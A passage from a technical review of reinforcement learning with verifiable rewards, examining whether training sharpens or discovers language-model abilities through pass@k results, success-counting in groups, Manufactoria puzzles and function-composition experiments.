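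The limit is therefore the number of attempts that someone can run. Yue and colleagues calculate that typing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a given 200-token answer with a probability of roughly 10<sup>−895</sup>. They expect that training might find a solution with a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 per attempt, given millions of attempts, but that a chance of 1 in 10 billion is practically out of reach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5 million attempts. If every one had gone to a single problem, a 1-in-100,000 solution would have turned up about 50 times, while a 1-in-10-billion solution would have had about one chance in 2,000 of turning up at all.

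The formula also adjusts each question separately, whereas a real model uses one set of weights for every question. An update that rewards success on an easy problem therefore changes the probabilities on a harder one too. This could raise a solution's probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000 before it ever appears in an attempt. Once it appears, training could reinforce it directly. The formula implies that pass@k never falls on any question, since correct answers only gain probability. Yue and colleagues measured drops in pass@k, so the formula doesn't fully describe actual training.

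### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k therefore exaggerates what base models can do in mathematics. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning that leads to it are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.)

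The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A smaller language model judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions to read by hand. It checked each solution several times, and the results were reported for three standards of agreement among its verdicts.

When only final answers were checked, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, whose problems came out too late to be in the base model's training data. On two easier benchmarks, the base model could also reach most answers through correct reasoning, given enough attempts, and the trained model's advantage was small. The trained model had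 no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch with the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Yue and colleagues expected the objection about guessing, so they read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound reasoning for five of the six that they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These checks show that the base model's successes were not all luck, but they involve a 7-billion-weight model and very few AIME problems. They don't contradict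 the gap that Wen and colleagues found in a larger model.

That gap depends on the judge, however. Wen and colleagues mention that training may produce more reasoning in which this particular judge finds no error, even if that reasoning isn't always correct. Training on answers also leaves some flaws in the reasoning. After 400 steps, the trained model answered many of its training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical one of these problems, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct, so further training on those problems cannot remove the flaws.

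Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning if such reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, and if each group of attempts contains both successes and failures. Attempts with correct reasoning then have a positive expected advantage and the others a negative one, even though the verifier checks only the answers. The theorem explains how scoring answers can improve reasoning, but it assumes a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it describes sharpening of good reasoning.

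Their programming results avoid the problem of guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Two models trained by RLVR from the same distilled base had higher pass@k than that base at up to 1,024 attempts. One did so on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the other on its sixth version. Wu and colleagues tested the same models with 2,048 attempts per problem on the two latest versions and found almost no difference. On the sixth version, the base model solved 64.1% of the problems, and the trained models solved 63.4% and 62.6%. The two teams may have used different settings, which could explain part of the discrepancy, but a lead at 1,024 attempts is weak evidence that the trained models would stay ahead with more attempts.

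### Puzzles that seemed impossible before training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, so they trained for much longer and included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate new problems and check the answers. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. To keep its attempts varied, they took steps such as periodically replacing the reference copy of the model, which limits how far training can drift. They reported that on many tasks the base model failed however often they sampled it, while the trained model reached 100%.

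*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four of ProRL's eight authors, retested these models. Wu and colleagues noticed that the base model often lost points for formatting. For example, it wrote a palindrome with spaces between the letters, or gave prime factors with exponents where the verifier required a plain product. The ProRL model had learned the expected forms by training on Reasoning Gym. The researchers made the instructions clearer, changed the verifier to accept equivalent forms, and then sampled up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

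| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base, at that number | ProRL, at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coloring a graph, hard version | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coloring a graph with 20 points | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Finding the rule behind a row of numbers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
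| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Working out family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100.0 | 88.0 |

Coloring a graph means giving each point a color so that no two connected points match. On graphs with 20 points, the base model solved 90% of the puzzles when given 4,096 attempts at each, so for most of them training made a rare success reliable. A test with one attempt per puzzle would have shown the success rate rising from 0% to 88%, which could be mistaken for a new ability.

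The retest doesn't fully refute the claim. The base model failed to solve about a tenth of the 20-point graphs in 4,096 attempts each, and the trained model solved all of those. The trained model also kept its lead on rows of numbers and on Boxnet after the corrections for formatting. The base model's scores on all three puzzles were still rising at the largest number of attempts tested, so it might have caught up with more. But lucky guesses may account for part of the rise, because the verifier checks only the final answer. Wen and colleagues identified the same weakness in mathematics.

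Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gains may come from coordinating operations better, when the base model can already do each one separately. The puzzles are also fairly familiar, so success on them is weaker evidence about unprecedented objectives than success in a newly invented system would be.

### Problems that training loses

Wu and colleagues recorded which of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge each model solved at least once. A later version of ProRL's model and its base solved 2,388 questions in common. Only the trained model solved another 48, only the base solved another 175, and neither solved the remaining 793.

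Wu and colleagues point out that the gains made up only 2% of the trained model's successes. This share was bound to be small, because the base model had already solved three quarters of the questions. The trained model solved about 6% of the 841 questions the base model had missed, and failed about 7% of those the base model had solved. So training did bring some new questions within reach, but it put others out of reach at a similar rate.

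Some questions will switch between solved and unsolved by chance even if a researcher samples the same model twice. One model with 14 billion weights gained 16 questions and lost 23. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, but chance can't plausibly explain a split of 48 to 175.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace the losses to the shared weights. After a small update on an attempt $y$ at problem $x$, the probability of another attempt $y'$ at problem $x'$ changes by approximately

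$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,A(x,y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage of the attempt. The product in brackets measures whether the same changes in the weights would make both attempts more likely. Rewarding one solution makes the other more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nguyen and colleagues call the second case negative interference. Under this equation, training on one problem can therefore bring a solution to another within reach or push it out of reach.

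In experiments on about 40,000 mathematics problems, training increasingly interfered with the base model's correct solutions. Most successes came from problems the model could already solve often, so those problems dominated the updates. Correct solutions to harder problems became rarer, and once they stopped appearing in the groups, the scores could no longer make them more likely. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

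The same team then changed the recipe to focus on problems the model rarely solved and to preserve its earlier behavior. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, pass@k at large k rose throughout training, whereas it declined under ordinary GRPO. So the narrowing seems to come from the usual way of running RLVR, and it can be avoided while still using verifiable rewards.

Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and the same mathematics problems. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher with one attempt per problem, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and RLVR 55.2%. This comparison is fairer than Yue and colleagues' comparison with a distilled model, because both methods trained on the same problems. It still shows that training on worked solutions widened the range of problems the model could solve given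 many attempts, while training on a score alone narrowed it.

### What zero successes can prove

A claim of discovery usually rests on a base model that never succeeded. If it fails $n$ times in a row on a problem, the highest success rate that remains compatible with the failures, at the usual 95% level, is

$$u_n = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At this rate, $n$ straight failures would happen 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would be rarer still.

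| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

At a success rate of 2.3%, about one in six groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from. So 128 failed attempts cannot rule out that training only made an existing ability more reliable.

AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that the model solved four AIME problems on which its base model failed 64 times. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the base model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

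Combining many problems gives a tighter bound, but only on the average success rate. If a base model fails 128 times on each of 100 problems, the 12,800 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.023%. That average could come from a rate of 2.3% on one problem and zero on the other 99. Testing many problems also produces false discoveries. If the true rate were 2.3% on all 100, about five of them would show no success in 128 attempts, and a researcher who picked out those five would wrongly conclude that the base model could not solve them.

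### Discovery at a stated budget

A claim of discovery therefore has to specify a number of attempts. Training achieves discovery at budget $N$ on a type of problem if the base model fails in all $N$ attempts at each problem tested, and the trained model usually solves new problems of the same type in a single attempt. The problems have to be new because a model can memorize the answers to problems it saw in training. Both models need clear instructions about the answer format, and the verifier has to be hard to satisfy by guessing.

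The same result can count as discovery at one budget and sharpening at a larger one, as with the four AIME problems. A sensible minimum for $N$ is the number of attempts that training makes at a problem. A run that returns to a problem 100 times with groups of 16 makes 1,600 attempts, so a base model that failed all 128 attempts might well have succeeded by luck during that run. The definition also applies to reports of discovery in Manufactoria and in an invented grammar of rewriting rules, where the budget determines how rare a solution could have been before training.

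## Why training needs a first success, and how one can be supplied

RLVR can make a rare solution common only if the model produces that solution during training. When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from a right-or-wrong score, so the outcome depends on how many groups contain a success. A developer can estimate that number before training starts.

### Counting the groups that contain a success

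Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-q)^N$, so the chance that the group contains at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-q)^N$$

A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 16 has 6,400 groups. Multiplying 6,400 by the probability that a group contains at least one success gives the expected number of groups with a success.

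| Success rate per attempt | Share of groups with a success | Expected number of such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 951 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 1 |

In the last row, the whole run has a 36% chance of containing no success. Even if one occurs, it affects a single update, and the model may not produce another success.

When $q$ is very small, the formula is close to $Nq$, so the expected number of groups with a success is close to the total number of attempts times $q$. Splitting the same attempts into larger or smaller groups then makes little difference. Group size matters more when a group is likely to contain several successes, because ten successes in one group still make only one useful group.

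$q$ tends to be small for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) train agents on long computing tasks in a project called *TEV*. They calculate that, with groups of eight attempts, 66% of groups contain no success when the success rate is 5%, and 92% when it is 1%. They report that open models without further training solve such tasks roughly one time in ten or less.

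Sampling more attempts at each update does not fully solve the problem, because the exact gradient also shrinks with $q$. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=q\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ succeeds}\big]$$

The first factor is the success rate, and the second is the average change in the weights that would make a successful attempt more likely. So if a solution is a thousand times rarer, the update toward it is usually about a thousand times smaller, even with unlimited samples.

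In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a very simple transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that has to carry out a chain of operations. If the score covers only the final result, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small once the chain exceeds a certain length. Supervised fine-tuning can still teach the longer chains, because it gives feedback on every step. Their model already performs each operation perfectly and only has to learn to put them in order, so this is a favorable case.

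### What coverage means

Theorists use the word "coverage" for how much probability a base model gives to good responses. If a good response has probability $q$, the model needs $1/q$ attempts on average to produce the first one. A training method that learns only from the model's own samples cannot avoid this wait, however well it uses its successes.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite two theoretical papers on how often a base model samples good responses. According to their summary, Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi showed in 2025 that this rate bounds the efficiency of exploration in later reinforcement learning, and Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues showed that next-token pretraining affects the rate.

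Two models can have nearly the same average error in predicting the next token, the usual measure of pretraining, and still differ greatly in coverage. Suppose a response is right for one text in a thousand, and one model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 while another gives it 1 in 100,000. Their average errors differ by only about 0.005 in natural-log units, but the second model needs 100 times as many attempts to produce the response once. An objective with little precedent depends on rare solutions, so a model that predicts ordinary text very well may still have poor coverage of what the objective requires.

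### How many successes a run needs

In the key-and-hammer world, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote every game their models learned from, so they could set the coverage. The relevant action is switching to the hammer after two failures with the key, when a changed lock has become the more likely explanation.

To make that switch rare, the researchers mixed games from two scripted players. One switched at sensible moments, and the other kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win during the later reinforcement learning. By changing the mix, the researchers lowered the frequency of the switch after two failures from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. The models closely matched these frequencies. The researchers then trained them with GRPO for 102,400 attempts, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within four to seven moves and 0 otherwise.

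The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. This threshold is low, but few runs were near it. Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rules, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some of them. In one run, the model's probability of switching on one rule rose by 93 points even though it never tried the alternative tool there. It seems to have learned a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure, which successes on any of the rules could strengthen.

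At the highest frequency, 1 in 23, the model learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs. At 1 in 232 or below, it failed to learn this in all 90 runs, and training reduced the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The key won most games, so most updates made the model more likely to use the key and therefore less likely to use the other tool. A strategy that never earns a reward can therefore become rarer during training, which makes it harder to find later.

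Runs with identical settings often ended differently. To predict the outcome, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues computed the expected number of groups in which the new action wins at least once:

$$D=\sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the base model's chance of winning problem $i$ by switching in time, $N$ is the group size, and $r$ is how often the run presents each problem. The calculation is the same as the earlier one, except that successes with the key don't count, because the model learns nothing about the hammer from them.

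Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was about 10% when $D$ was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was 80. Very large groups did badly because they kept $D$ low. With groups of 256, the usual number of attempts covers only 400 problems, about 20 of which involve a changed lock, so $D$ cannot go much above 20 however often the hammer wins within those groups. Only 1 of 10 runs learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16. When the same 400 problems were presented eight times each, all 10 runs learned it.

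The researchers then returned to the frequency of 1 in 232, at which no run had succeeded, and trained with four or eight times as many attempts. Of 20 runs, 15 learned to switch, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula implies that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts. So the earlier failures did not mark a fixed limit on what training could teach. However, a base model that switches once in 232 decisions would also be likely to switch at least once in several hundred attempts, so the result counts as discovery only if the base model is allowed few attempts. Otherwise it is sharpening.

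Progress also accumulates within a run before it becomes visible. The researchers split the same number of attempts into one, two, four or eight runs, each starting from the base model. At least one run learned the switch for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 models, respectively. After 100 training steps on problems that the run presented eight times each, the chance of a winning switch on those problems had grown about sixfold, a gain that restarting would lose. A developer whose run seems stuck may therefore do better to continue it, although the plateau alone does not show whether success is close.

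Across 910 runs testing twelve changes to the training recipe, the number of successful groups also predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems did. But a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer multiplied the number of successful groups required by two to three, and a strong penalty for drifting from the base model multiplied it by about one and a half. The threshold of 35 therefore describes only the small world and recipe in which it was measured.

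The largest of these models had 85 million weights, and the experiment tested only one kind of conflict between habit and evidence. The researchers also tried the game with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, but could not run the training. The model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies. Nobody has yet shown that the count predicts learning in a model trained on human text.

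### Manufactoria, an invented programming language

*Manufactoria* was an online puzzle game from 2010 in which players built factories to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored symbols. A part called a puller removes a symbol from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to the symbol's color, and a part called a painter adds a symbol to the end. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a text-based programming language and made 14 families of problems for it. The problems belong to DELTA, a benchmark that also includes programs for simulating bouncing balls.

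Sun and colleagues think the language is new to any model because they wrote its text syntax and the problems themselves, and because solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites. They also argue that a machine with so few parts requires different methods from ordinary programming.

That last argument is less convincing for HAS, the problem family in their main experiment. In a HAS problem, the task is to build a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence somewhere, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). The textbook method is a finite-state machine, a program that remembers only which of a few states it is in. Here the state is how much of the sequence it has just seen.

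| Seen so far | If the next symbol is blue | If the next symbol is red |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | B | nothing |
| B | B | BR |
| BR | B | BRR |
| BRR | B | accept |

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, and its prompt explained the language and included a small example program. In one failed attempt that the researchers reprint, the model chose a finite-state machine with suitable states. But its program left out the keyword that declares a state to be a puller, and it rejected the robot whenever a symbol didn't continue the sequence. Even with the syntax fixed, the program would have accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR. This example may not be typical, but in it the model used a sound general method and made mistakes in the details.

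The base model solved 0% of HAS problems at pass@128. Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 742 of them and held back another 100 for evaluation. Each training step used 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Training made no progress when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

Next they rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so that failed attempts could earn different scores. The scores rose but leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. One possible reason is that a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct, so it can earn partial credit without detecting any sequence.

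In the recipe that worked, the researchers gave partial credit during a warm-up and then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model reached 100% on the test problems. The researchers call this sudden success after a long plateau "grokking".

The model may have had some successes during the plateau. At 768 attempts per step, 450 steps make about 346,000 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced around 350 successful programs. This fits the finding from the key-and-hammer world that successes can build up for a long time before the average score noticeably rises. The threshold may be quite different for a larger model on a harder task.

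Those attempts also amount to roughly 470 for each training problem, not counting the warm-up. The researchers therefore showed discovery at a budget of 128 attempts, on new problems of the same type, but not that the base model would fail 470 times in a row. However, direct training failed, which suggests that complete solutions were too rare for an ordinary run to use. The same plateau and jump appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

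Sun and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with a curriculum, a sequence of easier problems. The model first learned three basic families of problems, such as accepting a tape that begins with a given sequence. It then trained on one of two families of similar difficulty, REGEX or COMPR, before moving to HAS. In REGEX, a factory must recognize tapes that match a pattern, such as one or more copies of red-blue-red followed by an optional blue. In COMPR, it treats the tape as a binary number and checks whether the number is large enough. The model trained on REGEX went on to master HAS almost completely, while the one trained on COMPR stayed at a low success rate. The researchers think this is because REGEX and HAS both require matching parts of a sequence. That makes sense, but it rests on one comparison.

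Partial credit failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory has to put a given sequence at the front of the tape. The machine can add symbols only at the end, so one solution is to paint a yellow marker there, then the new sequence, and then move the old symbols one at a time from the front to the end until the marker reaches the front. Removing the marker leaves the new sequence in front of the old one. During training, the share of tests passed rose modestly and leveled off, while the share of complete solutions stayed at zero.

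PREPEND may be better evidence than HAS on whether reinforcement learning can make a model competent at any objective. HAS uses an unfamiliar notation, but the base model could already describe the textbook method it requires. PREPEND requires a method suited to this particular machine, and passing a few more tests did not lead the model to it. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limits and the difficulty of the problems, so a larger model might succeed with the same warm-up.

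### Other ways to supply a success

Developers tried graded scores before the term RLVR existed. In *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (2024), Padula and Soemers used PPO to train language models to simplify short sums, with a score that rose as the answer got closer to the right one. They had limited success even on this task and suggested that reinforcement learning might suit small adjustments better than new tasks. By their formula, an answer that is wrong by 1 earns 95% of the full score, so the model had little to gain from being exact. Results from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later models have superseded their general conclusion, but a graded score can still leave a model producing near misses.

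Hu and colleagues designed a more informative score for agents that repair databases, analyze data or write software. For each task, a program first creates the complete correct result, such as a clean sales database, and then damages it to make the files that the agent receives. Because the program knows what the files should look like after each stage of the repair, it can score an agent's unfinished work from 0 to 1. The total reward is

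$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{the attempt passes}]+0.25\,\Phi$$

where $\Phi$ is the progress score for the final state of the files. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so partial progress never outranks success.

In one group of eight attempts at a database task, every attempt would have scored zero under a right-or-wrong reward. Two submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of space for text, and one built the complete database but didn't submit it. The progress score could still rank the attempts, and the one with the complete database received full marks for progress.

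Solved examples in the prompt can raise the success rate directly. Agashe and colleagues began training with two solved examples before half of the problems, then steadily reduced that share to zero by the end, so the final model had to work without them. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy reached 75.7% on sorting words, 22 points higher than with ordinary GRPO training, and 60.7% on making 24 from four numbers, 13 points higher. The gains on the other three puzzles were under five points.

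In the programming language Q, a model trained with temporary examples in its prompts solved 26.3% of problems, compared with 5.0% after ordinary GRPO training, even though both runs gave partial credit for tests passed. The examples contained verified code but no explanations. Before training, the base model solved 0.4% of the problems with examples in the prompt. At that rate, about 3% of groups of eight attempts would contain a complete solution, compared with almost none without examples.

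Examples did not always help. With a different training algorithm, they lowered accuracy on grids of numbers from 8.7% to 1.7% and slightly lowered it on rows of numbers. The researchers suggest that examples have to match the structure of the task. Extra early successes also may not have caused all the gains. On rows of numbers, examples lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, yet training with GRPO and temporary examples ended almost five points higher.

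Developers can also train the model on complete demonstrations before reinforcement learning, or start its attempts partway through a known solution. Huang and colleagues mention two methods that do the latter, POPE and PrefixRL, which give the model the opening of a solution so that it has less left to find. Developers can also save the model's own rare successes and reuse them in later updates. Sun and colleagues found that this made the sudden rise on HAS come earlier, although the model then took longer to converge. Adding feedback from failed tests and letting the model continue its answer also made the rise come earlier, but made training less stable.

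A mixture of easy and hard problems can act as a curriculum without anyone scheduling it. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the model first succeeds on easy problems, and learning those raises its success rate on slightly harder ones until it begins to solve them too. If the next level of difficulty is too much harder, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. A run that included every length from shortest to longest improved steadily, while runs with large gaps between lengths stalled for long periods, and some did not recover.

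The usual way of rewarding novelty can't provide a first success. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) give a bonus for unusual solutions only when the answer is correct, so if every attempt fails, every bonus is zero. They restricted the bonus because giving it for all attempts made training unstable, since the model could get it by writing unusual nonsense. Their method improved pass@k on mathematics at up to 64 attempts, so it does help a model vary its successes. It could help with an unsolved problem only indirectly, through what the model learns from problems it can already solve.

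### Problems that stay unlearned after a success

Some problems stay hard even when the model occasionally solves them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table gives percentages of these hard problems. The first two columns include only problems whose classification held in all three training runs, while the third includes every problem with no success in at least one run.

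| Model | Learned | Unlearned despite successes | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether these problems went unlearned because they had too few successes. They took many more samples and reused old successes so that every problem had exactly one correct attempt in each group of eight, but the gap between learned and unlearned problems remained. It also remained when they trained on the unlearned problems alone with groups of 64, when they fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from a stronger one, and when they removed the penalty for drifting from the base model.

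They then compared the gradients of correct attempts, which show how each success would change the weights. For the unlearned problems, these changes had little in common with those from other problems, or even with one another. They also used a language model to grade the reasoning, and it often rated the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems as poor. In one example, a model gave the right volume for a three-dimensional region after describing the region as a flat square.

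This helps explain why counting successes worked so well in the key-and-hammer world. There, a success with the new tool always came from the right strategy, and successes on all nine rules strengthened the same habit. In mathematics, however, a correct answer can come from a mistake that happens to work, and reinforcing that mistake does little to help with other problems. A success seems most useful when it comes from a method that also works on other problems.

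The researchers tried to supply such a method by adding similar problems and by splitting the originals into smaller parts. The models learned the added problems, especially the smaller parts, but barely improved on the originals. With much longer training, scores rose sharply on some problems the models had not learned but fell on others, which suggests memorization.

Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning made the gradients of hard problems more alike. Chen and colleagues see this as a promising remedy, but they measured the gradients, not whether the problems became learnable. The models had at most 3 billion weights, and the 10% cut-off is arbitrary. The study shows that a first success is not always enough, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a large model.

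### Whether the help contains the solution

A skeptic could object that partial credit and curricula add the designer's knowledge to training. If someone has to understand the solution well enough to reward steps toward it, training has not made the model competent at an objective that nobody knows how to pursue. The usual reply is that a progress score measures how well the model did without giving it a method to follow.

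How much knowledge an aid contains varies a great deal.

| Aid | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Computing time |
| Credit for each test passed | Separate tests of the result |
| Easier problems | Tasks that build skills the target also needs |
| Credit for intermediate states | The correct state at each stage |
| Examples in the prompt | A few solutions |
| Training on demonstrations | Solutions, usually a larger number |

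The reply works best for the warm-up on HAS. The warm-up gave partial credit using the same tests as the strict reward, so a designer who could recognize a finished solution already had everything the warm-up needed. The tests included no states, transitions or code, so someone with no idea how to program the machine could have written them.

It is weaker for the score that Hu and colleagues use. That score doesn't prescribe a method, since two agents that reach the same files by different routes get the same reward. But it depends on a list of stages that a program generated in advance, and an agent gets credit for a stage only to the extent that it has completed the earlier stages that stage requires. A strategy that skipped those stages would earn little credit until it produced the final result. For an objective that people have never achieved, perhaps nobody knows which stages belong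 on the list.

The curriculum for HAS depended on choosing REGEX instead of COMPR, though the two families looked about equally difficult beforehand. A designer who doesn't know which one will help can try both and keep the one that works, but this takes more computing. Sun and colleagues needed 16 high-end processors for about three days to train for 1,000 steps, so it is practical to try a few families but not thousands.

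Demonstrations and worked examples are harder to defend because they show at least part of the method. For the puzzles that Agashe and colleagues used, another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the reasoning in the examples. The student model may still have become better than its examples through training, but it didn't have to find a first working method by itself.

Some strange objectives don't need this help because their scores are already graded. If the score is a count of paperclips, an attempt that makes three scores higher than one that makes two, and a survival game can give a reward for every extra move the player survives. Fewer groups of attempts would then have identical scores. Training on a graded score can still fail to reach a good strategy, as it did on PREPEND, where small improvements earned reward on the tests but never led to a complete program.

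## Building new procedures from skills the model already has

A model can fail at a problem every time even though it can do each step of a solution. For example, it might be able to program every operation that a PREPEND problem in Manufactoria requires but never combine them.

Composition means combining operations a model can already perform individually into a procedure it doesn't yet produce. Sharpening, by contrast, requires the model to already produce complete solutions occasionally, while creation from nothing would involve new operations. If RLVR can compose, human text needs to contain only the parts of a strategy for an unprecedented objective.

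A base model needs to learn composition for a task when it has the primitive skills but almost no full-solution support. Primitive skills are the single operations that a solution needs and that researchers can test separately. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Researchers usually study composition with invented operations, because nobody can list every procedure in the text that a commercial model learned from.

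### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, with names that don't reveal what they do. `func_16` removes repeated neighbors, so it turns "aab" into "ab", and `func_15` puts the marks « and » around every character. A composition feeds the output of one function into another, and the order can matter. Applying `func_16` and then `func_15` turns "aab" into «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's before `func_16` is applied.

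The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. They showed the model each function's code, kept its correct predictions, and fine-tuned it on those predictions with the code left out of the prompt, so it had to remember what each function did. They then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model with GRPO on compositions from one set, and tested it on compositions from the other. The reward was 1 for a correct output string and 0 for anything else.

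Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs of functions and near zero on longer chains. After training on pairs, the model reached 64% accuracy on new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to almost 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although it had never trained on chains longer than two.

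Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. This method samples attempts, throws away the failures, and trains the model to imitate the successes by ordinary next-token prediction. After several rounds the model solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of chains of three.

The model's mistakes also changed. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model mostly failed because it ignored the composition, for instance by working out only one function, or misread how the functions were nested. Afterward it never ignored the composition, and its most common mistake was getting a single function's output wrong.

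On long chains, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew with more attempts per problem. On chains of five functions, it rose from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the base model caught up. The starting model did catch up on single functions and pairs, because it could already solve most of those problems given enough attempts.

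So the model already had a considerable chance of fully solving the pairs it trained on. Reinforcement learning made short compositions reliable, which made longer ones possible. The experiment does not show that RLVR can teach composition to a model that never composes. Llama had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary program code, where nested functions are common, and may have learned the general idea of nesting there.

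### A grammar that makes every step visible

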